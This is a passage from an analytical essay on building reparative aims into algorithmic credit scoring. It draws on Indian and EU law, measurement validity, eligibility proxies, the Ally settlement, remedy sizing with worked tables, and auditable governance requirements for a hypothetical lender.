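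Reservation usually changes the cut-off, not the score. If 27 of 100 places are reserved, a candidate from an eligible group might get in with 68 when the general cut-off is 75. A machine-learned score could be used in the same way, though the leading cases concern exams and human selection. Excluding the "creamy layer", the better-off members of an eligible group, makes the system partly a form of equity. Under a similar rule, Carla, who earns $120,000, would get nothing for her grandparents' farm. In 2022, India's Supreme Court moved further from repair by upholding a 10% reservation for poorer people outside the existing groups, who did not have to show a history of discrimination.

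### Positive action and sensitive data in the European Union

EU law calls such preferences positive action. The Court of Justice has mostly tested them in cases about women's employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically chose the woman whenever a man and a woman were equally qualified. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for an equally qualified woman, provided that the employer also considered any reasons specific to the man for choosing him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a woman who was slightly less qualified than a male candidate.

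These rulings make it hard to justify a reparative rule inside an automated score. Extra points would often put a less qualified person first, and an automatic tie-break would lack the individual assessment that led the Court to uphold the rule in *Marschall*. Measures outside the score are legally safer. In *Badeck* (2000), for example, the Court accepted rules that reserved training places for women and guaranteed qualified women interviews. The EU's race equality directive lets member states "compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin". This wording seems closer to repair, but the Court does not appear to have decided how far it would protect a lender.

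*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) makes a case about EU law much like Kim's about American law. It argues that many fairness methods prevent discrimination, and that lawyers who classify them as positive action wrongly assume the unadjusted algorithm was neutral. If courts agreed, developers could correct a biased model without meeting the strict tests in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*.

They would also need data on race or ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally prohibits using. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass the data to others, and must delete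 the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

The exception covers correcting bias that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bank could use it to discover that its model underestimates how often Roma applicants repay, and fix the error. The exception would not entitle the bank to give Roma applicants extra points for past persecution, and the duty to delete the data would make such a preference difficult to run for years. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the provision yet.

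## Turning reparative aims into requirements that can be tested

A lender can check "approval rates shall differ by less than 5 points" on one batch of decisions. If it approves 520 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 560 of 1,000 from group B, the rates are 52% and 56%, and anyone with the list can confirm that the batch passes. (The next batch might not, because with groups of this size chance alone can move the gap by about 4 points either way.)

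Nobody can check the requirement "the system shall repair past exclusion" by reviewing a lender's decisions alone. Two auditors could read the same 2,000 decisions correctly and still disagree about whether the lender had complied, because one might be thinking of mortgages this lender refused in the 1960s and the other of everything segregation did to the city. The decisions also don't record whom the lender excluded in the past, what those people lost or how much the lender has already paid back.

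In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". They think it is too vague to verify, and want engineers to specify whom the rule protects, which characteristics the system should not normally use, which facts it may use even if groups fare differently as a result, and which measure of fairness applies. These details are enough for most requirements about equality, but a requirement about repair must also specify a past event and what is owed because of it.

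Few organisations write even the simpler kind of requirement carefully. According to *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), most companies rely on checklists and team discussions. Developers interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) often worked out their requirements as they examined the data. This can work when the problem is an unbalanced dataset, but evidence of a historical injustice is more likely to be in an archive.

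### Nine things to decide

Take an invented lender that refused all mortgages in twelve districts of its city from 1950 to 1970. This year it has 10,000 applicants, and 2,000 of them descend from people it excluded. If it wants to make amends, its specification has to fix:

1. the wrong
2. the party responsible
3. who is eligible
4. the counterfactual baseline, meaning how these families would have fared without the wrong
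5. what the lender gives them
6. how much it gives
7. the stopping rule
8. the test
9. who may change any of this

The scope of the wrong is hard to define. "Historical discrimination" is too broad for anyone to check. A list of refused applications is easy to check, but it leaves out families who never applied because they knew they would be refused. The lender could cover everyone who lived in the twelve districts, much as So and colleagues used a neighbourhood's grade as a proxy for how officials and lenders saw it. This definition would include some people who never wanted a mortgage.

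Responsibility is simple to assign if the lender acted alone and still exists. If four banks refused the same families, the lender could pay in proportion to its share of the refusals, or pay everyone in full and try to recover the rest from the other three. The second option is better for the families, especially if one of the banks has closed. The specification should name the lender rather than just "the system", because another company may have built the model. American fair lending law, for example, covers companies that give credit but not those that only sell credit scores.

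### Concepts and proxies

The remaining choices depend on things the lender can't observe directly, especially how much harm it did. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings to computer science a distinction social scientists have long used, between a concept and the proxy people measure in its place. Here the concept is harm from exclusion, and a gap in credit scores is one possible proxy.

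They argue that many unfair results come from confusing the two. Britain's Universal Credit system, for instance, measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and so lost benefits.

A good proxy has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The lender's method would have the same problem if it put the harm at 8 points using this year's applicants and 19 using last year's.

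The proxy also has to be valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and the lender could check its estimate against all of them. The figure should look plausible (face validity) and cover everything that matters about the harm (content validity). A gap in scores, for example, leaves out the years a family spent in bad rented housing. The figure should agree with other sound estimates, such as one from house prices (convergent validity), without mainly reflecting something else, such as the applicants' ages (discriminant validity). It should help predict facts that were not used to calculate it, such as how much people inherited (predictive validity), and support reasonable hypotheses, such as that families refused in 1950 lost more than those refused in 1969 (hypothesis validity). Finally, the lender has to look at what happens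 when it acts on the figure (consequential validity).

Validity is always a matter of degree, so it can't be another item on a checklist. A lender could meet its requirement exactly and still be measuring the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach think parity measures have this problem when the aim is justice, because measures that leave justice out would probably do little to remedy historical wrongs. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that an organisation with no agreed definition still implements one, so waiting for everyone to agree doesn't help either.

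The credit score may predict repayment less accurately for some applicants than for others. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) criticises lenders and regulators for comparing approval and interest rates while overlooking such differences in accuracy. If the lender has few records of families like the 2,000, part of the gap in scores may come from that lack of data.

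### Finding the people who are eligible

The lender's files don't show which applicants are descendants. Suppose it uses as a proxy whether an applicant's family had an address in the twelve districts before 1970. This also avoids using race as an input, which the law may forbid. The proxy finds 80% of the descendants and wrongly includes 10% of everyone else.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
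|---|---|---|---|
| Descend from people the lender excluded | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Do not | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The proxy classifies 88% of applicants correctly, but a third of the people it selects are ineligible because other applicants outnumber descendants four to one. If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants were descendants, the same proxy would select 400 of them and 950 other people, so 70% of the recipients would be ineligible.

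A stricter proxy might require ten years at the address. If it identified 50% of the descendants and wrongly included 2% of non-descendants, only 160 of 1,160 recipients would be ineligible, but 1,000 descendants would get nothing. No statistical method can determine whether excluding descendants is worse than including ineligible people.

American regulators faced this choice after 2013, when they accused the car lender Ally of letting dealers charge minority borrowers more interest. The Justice Department announced a settlement that included $80 million in compensation. The CFPB said that Ally's policy had harmed 235,000 people, but it had no record of their race and estimated it from their surnames and addresses. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee objected in a report that the bureau's director did not know any borrower's race when he announced the figure.

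According to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, the Justice Department first proposed a stricter method that would have strongly protected against paying white borrowers by mistake but would have reached only 36,000 to 143,000 people. Divided equally, $80 million comes to about $340 each for 235,000 people and $2,200 each for 36,000. The magazine also reports that in a study commissioned by a lenders' association, the surname method identified a customer's race correctly only 25% of the time.

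The critics were hardly neutral, but they were right that a proxy can be accurate enough to show that a group paid more on average and yet be a poor way to decide who should get a cheque. The CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* confirms that the cheques were still sent.

The hypothetical lender could use its proxy to invite people to apply and then ask them for documents. This would remove most of the 800 people the proxy wrongly included. But if a quarter of the 1,600 descendants it correctly identified had no papers, only 1,200 of the original 2,000 would receive anything. Kidney patients whose old blood tests had disappeared lost out in the same way. Accepting sworn statements would let some of those without papers qualify, but it would also let in some false claims. Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-reports to guesses about people's race or gender, and for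 the same reason the lender should at least let the 400 descendants the proxy missed come forward.

### The baseline and the amount

To measure the harm, the lender needs to estimate what the descendants' scores would have been if it had lent to their grandparents. It could compare their scores with those of families from similar districts where it did lend. Comparing them with all other applicants instead would give a larger gap, but that gap would include harm from other causes, such as bad schools and discrimination by employers.

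Another option is to compute the baseline. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) introduces a hypothetical earlier period in which two groups have the same qualifications, then uses simulation to estimate what qualifications each person would have had as a member of the other group. The calculation is precise, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups started out equal. That assumption removes the whole initial difference in qualifications, whether this lender, another institution or nobody was to blame for it.

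Some lenders choose a baseline implicitly. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who work on fair lending in the United States, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. One bank compared the default rates its model predicted for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates. If the predicted gap between the two groups was no wider than the past gap, the bank considered its risk of unfair lending low. Such a test cannot detect historical bias, because it uses the past gap as the baseline.

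Suppose the comparison with similar districts puts the harm at 5 points on a 100-point score, and the comparison with all other applicants puts it at 25. The lender normally approves people who score at least 70. For the 2,400 people its proxy selects, it could lower the cut-off by the estimated harm. Of these, 900 already score 70 or more, 240 fall in each of the five bands from 65–69 down to 45–49, and 300 score below 45. In the five bands, from highest to lowest, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40% of borrowers would default.

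| Estimated harm | Cut-off | Extra loans | Extra loans to ineligible people | Defaults on extra loans | Debt to the 2,000, at $1,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65 | 240 | 80 | 24 | $10 million |
| 10 points | 60 | 480 | 160 | 60 | $20 million |
| 15 points | 55 | 720 | 240 | 108 | $30 million |
| 20 points | 50 | 960 | 320 | 180 | $40 million |
| 25 points | 45 | 1,200 | 400 | 276 | $50 million |

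The table assumes that ineligible people are spread evenly across the bands. When the estimate rises from 5 points to 25, the lender makes five times as many extra loans but causes more than eleven times as many defaults. A borrower who defaults can lose her home, so a generous estimate can leave some of the people it was meant to help worse off than if the lender had refused them.

Cash payments don't carry this risk. If the true harm was 5 points and the lender pays for 25, the lender overpays but the recipients lose nothing. When the evidence is this uncertain, it makes sense to choose a low figure for extra loans and a higher one for cash. The statistical equity formula can't reflect this difference because it sets the size of the correction from past approval rates alone.

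### In the score, in the cut-off or outside the model

The lender could add 10 points to each selected person's score instead of lowering the cut-off to 60. The same people would get loans, but the score would no longer mean the same thing for everyone, which matters if anyone else uses it. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank where one program produces a risk score from facts such as nationality, and another uses that score to set credit limits. In such a bank, the 10 points could also raise people's credit limits without anyone deciding to raise them.

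Changing the cut-off is cleaner because the score still predicts repayment as well as it did before, and an auditor can see the adjustment and remove it when it is due to end. Like extra points, though, it helps only people near the cut-off. With a 10-point change, 480 of the 2,400 people selected get a loan they would otherwise have been refused. Another 900 would have been approved anyway, and 1,020 are still refused. Neither of these groups gains anything, although the harm to their families may have been just as great.

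A remedy outside the model can reach all of them. The lender could pay cash, contribute to deposits, reduce interest rates or pay for independent financial advice. This option best fits the idea of a debt, because what a family receives doesn't depend on whether one of its members wants a mortgage this year. Lenders are also most likely to resist it, because the cost appears in their accounts at once. But cash alone leaves the refusals in place. The lender could also lower the cut-off to 60, where no band has a default rate above 15%, and pay the rest of what it owes in money.

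Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, argue for another kind of outside help, a guarantee that covers part of a bank's losses. In their mathematical model, loans to two groups are equally profitable on average, but an ordinary bank overestimates the variance of one group's repayments (how widely they spread around the average). The bank's own rules limit the chance of a large loss, so it refuses the whole group and never learns that its estimate is wrong. The group has to borrow from a subprime bank at higher rates.

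A guarantee lets the ordinary bank lend and learn. After M loans its estimate of the variance is

(first estimate + sum of squared deviations from the average repayment) / (M + 1)

If the true variance is 25, the bank's first estimate is 100 and its limit is 36, then four loans bring the estimate down to 35 on average, and the bank no longer needs the guarantee. A real bank would want far more evidence, because this formula gives the first estimate only as much weight as a single loan. The model is convincing when the problem is the bank's ignorance, but it doesn't cover deeper damage. If exclusion left the descendants with less money to repay loans, the bank would learn this and might go on refusing them.

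### When the remedy ends

The guarantee ends when the bank knows enough. Other remedies can end on a fixed date, when a gap closes or when the lender has paid its debt. Ally's settlement combined a date with a gap. Besides paying compensation, the company had to refund discriminatory overcharges for three years unless it significantly reduced the disparities in markups. This was sensible because the disparities were themselves the wrong. ("Significantly" would still need a number before anyone could test it.)

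The current gap between groups is a poor guide to when a remedy for an old exclusion should end, since the gap could close just because other applicants lost their jobs. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it is also unrelated to what is owed. The American rules on special purpose credit programs, published in the Federal Register, require a written plan that states either how long the program will last or when the lender will reassess whether it is still needed. A lender that chose the second option could renew its program indefinitely.

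Paying off the debt is the best rule for repair if the lender measures repayment by claims paid rather than dollars spent. At 10 points, the lender owes $20 million. If it stopped after paying that amount to people its proxy selected, only about $13.3 million would go to descendants. It should continue until it has paid every proven claim, and keep the scheme open long enough for the 400 people it missed to hear about it. Someone would still have to decide when to stop looking for the last few people.

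### Small groups and gaming

A requirement that the remedy work equally well for everyone is hard to test when groups overlap. If the lender divides the 1,600 descendants it has found by sex, three age bands, disability and five parts of the city, it gets 60 groups of about 27 people. Even if the true approval rate were 50% in every group, about seven in ten groups would show a rate more than 5 points away from 50% by chance alone, so a rule that flags differences of that size would wrongly flag about 42 groups. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 385 people in each group, or about 23,000 in all.

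The lender could combine several years of data, or use statistical methods that estimate each group's results partly from data on similar groups. Both can hide a problem that affects one small group in one year. For the smallest groups, the lender would often learn more by having someone read all 27 files.

People may also change their behaviour to suit the test. Applicants might falsely claim to have had a grandmother in one of the twelve districts. A lender might raise its approval rate by discouraging weak applicants from applying. If it approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, the rate is 50%, but if it dissuades 200 of those it would have refused, the rate rises to 62.5% with no extra loans. Jacobs and Wallach describe schools that responded to teacher effectiveness scores by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test. It helps to track the numbers of loans and applications as well as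 rates, and to have outsiders follow up a random sample of people who enquired but never applied.

A fairness test may need safeguards against misuse by the people who run it. At one bank that Black and colleagues studied, modellers could check a draft model for bias without seeing anyone's race. The bank limited how often they could run the check, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden data on race.

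### Who can change the specification

A company can later undo most of these choices by revising a definition. In the interviews that Black and colleagues conducted, fair lending staff generally gave advice, while business executives could decide that a less discriminatory model wasn't worth the cost. Each firm set its own limit on how much accuracy it would give up. One participant described modellers who insisted on a score of 0.5 on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, and who would not consider an alternative that scored 0.49. The participant asked why a lender that accepts a 2.5 or 5% drop in a model's performance before retraining it couldn't accept a similar drop to reduce a disparity.

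The interviews also suggest that government examiners and legal risk might hold a lender to its promise. People at regulated lenders spent more time worrying about examiners than about lawsuits, and one said the bank wouldn't carry out its review at all without the legal risk. The researchers found most interviewees through their professional networks, but it is hard to see why the interviewees would exaggerate their employers' reluctance. If a lender promised repair voluntarily, no examiner would check that it kept the promise.

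The lender could have a court supervise the scheme, as with Ally, or give an independent trustee the money and the power to enforce the terms. It could also require a panel of descendants to approve any change to eligibility, the amount or the stopping rule. By contrast, under the American rules for special purpose credit programs, the lender itself decides whether its program qualifies.

### Recognition and control

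Approval rates don't measure some of what people want from repair. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* describes reparations in practice as recognition, concrete relief and direct support, and payments cover only part of that. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that institutions should make up for the alternatives a system closes off as well as for its bad decisions. A person whom an algorithm steers toward the wrong choice may lose time, confidence, relationships and the chance to reverse it. For example, a lender can't give a couple back the twenty years they spent saving for a house it would never have let them buy.

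It can, however, turn some of these aims into requirements about how it behaves, which an auditor can check:

- **Consent.** The lender uses a family's history only with written permission for that purpose. An auditor draws 200 records and looks for the forms.
- **Veto.** No new version of the model goes into use until the descendants' panel has approved it. The auditor compares the release dates with the panel's minutes.
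- **Withdrawal.** Anyone can have their records deleted within 30 days. The auditor has volunteers make requests and sees what happens. The requirement should also give a date for retraining, because deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.
- **A share of revenue.** If the lender sells a product built on these records, 5% of the revenue goes to a fund that the families control. The auditor reads the accounts, and checks that the lender hasn't credited the sales to some other product.

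Te Hiku Media's language specialists had something like a veto when they held back a speech model that misspelled their dialect. The veto worked because they understood the model and the station listened to them. But a lender could appoint a friendly panel, send it 300 pages two days before the vote and still pass the audit. Consent has a similar weakness, since someone who badly needs a mortgage may sign anything the lender gives her.

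An apology is even harder to test. An auditor can confirm that the lender published a statement with the right dates and figures, but not that the lender was sincere. The families may also value an apology less if they know that a specification required it.

Mignolo would also object that the lender has set the terms before anyone else is involved. A panel that can only approve or reject the lender's model has no say in whether there should be a model. The lender could reduce this problem by asking descendants to help write the specification, starting with the definition of the wrong. Leslie and colleagues take a looser approach in their guide for developers. It offers questions about power, participation and knowledge, and recommends different degrees of public involvement depending on a project's context, scale and possible effects. Open questions make it easier for people to raise something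 the developers hadn't thought of, but a lender can't fail them, so they are better for writing requirements than for replacing them.

If the lender settled on 10 points, its specification might look like this:

| Requirement | Test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme covers families who lived in the twelve districts between 1950 and 1970 | Compare the districts and dates with the lender's old files | Whether people just outside the boundary have a claim |
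| The lender pays every valid claim in full, then seeks contributions from the other banks | Check payments against the register of claims | Whether it should pay for harm that other banks did |
| At least 80% of eligible applicants receive an offer, and at most 10% of offers go to others | Trace the family histories of random samples of applicants and recipients | Which mistake is worse |
| The lender sets the harm at 10 points and publishes the range of estimates | Have a second team repeat the calculation | Which families make a fair comparison |
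| Each eligible person receives $10,000, less the agreed value of any extra loan | Inspect payment records | What a loan is worth, and whether money can stand for lost years |
| Extra loans go only to people in score bands where at most 15% default | Follow the loans for five years | How much risk borrowers should be free to take |
| The scheme ends after ten years or when the lender has paid every proven claim, whichever is later | Check the register of claims | How hard to look for people who haven't come forward |
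| A panel of descendants approves every change to the model or the scheme | Compare changes with the panel's minutes | Who chooses the panel, and whether it has enough time and advice |
| People can withdraw their records within 30 days, and the lender retrains the model within a year | Make trial requests and inspect the new training data | Whether a year is too long to wait |
| The lender publishes an account of what it did and apologises | Check the statement against the archive | Whether the families accept it |
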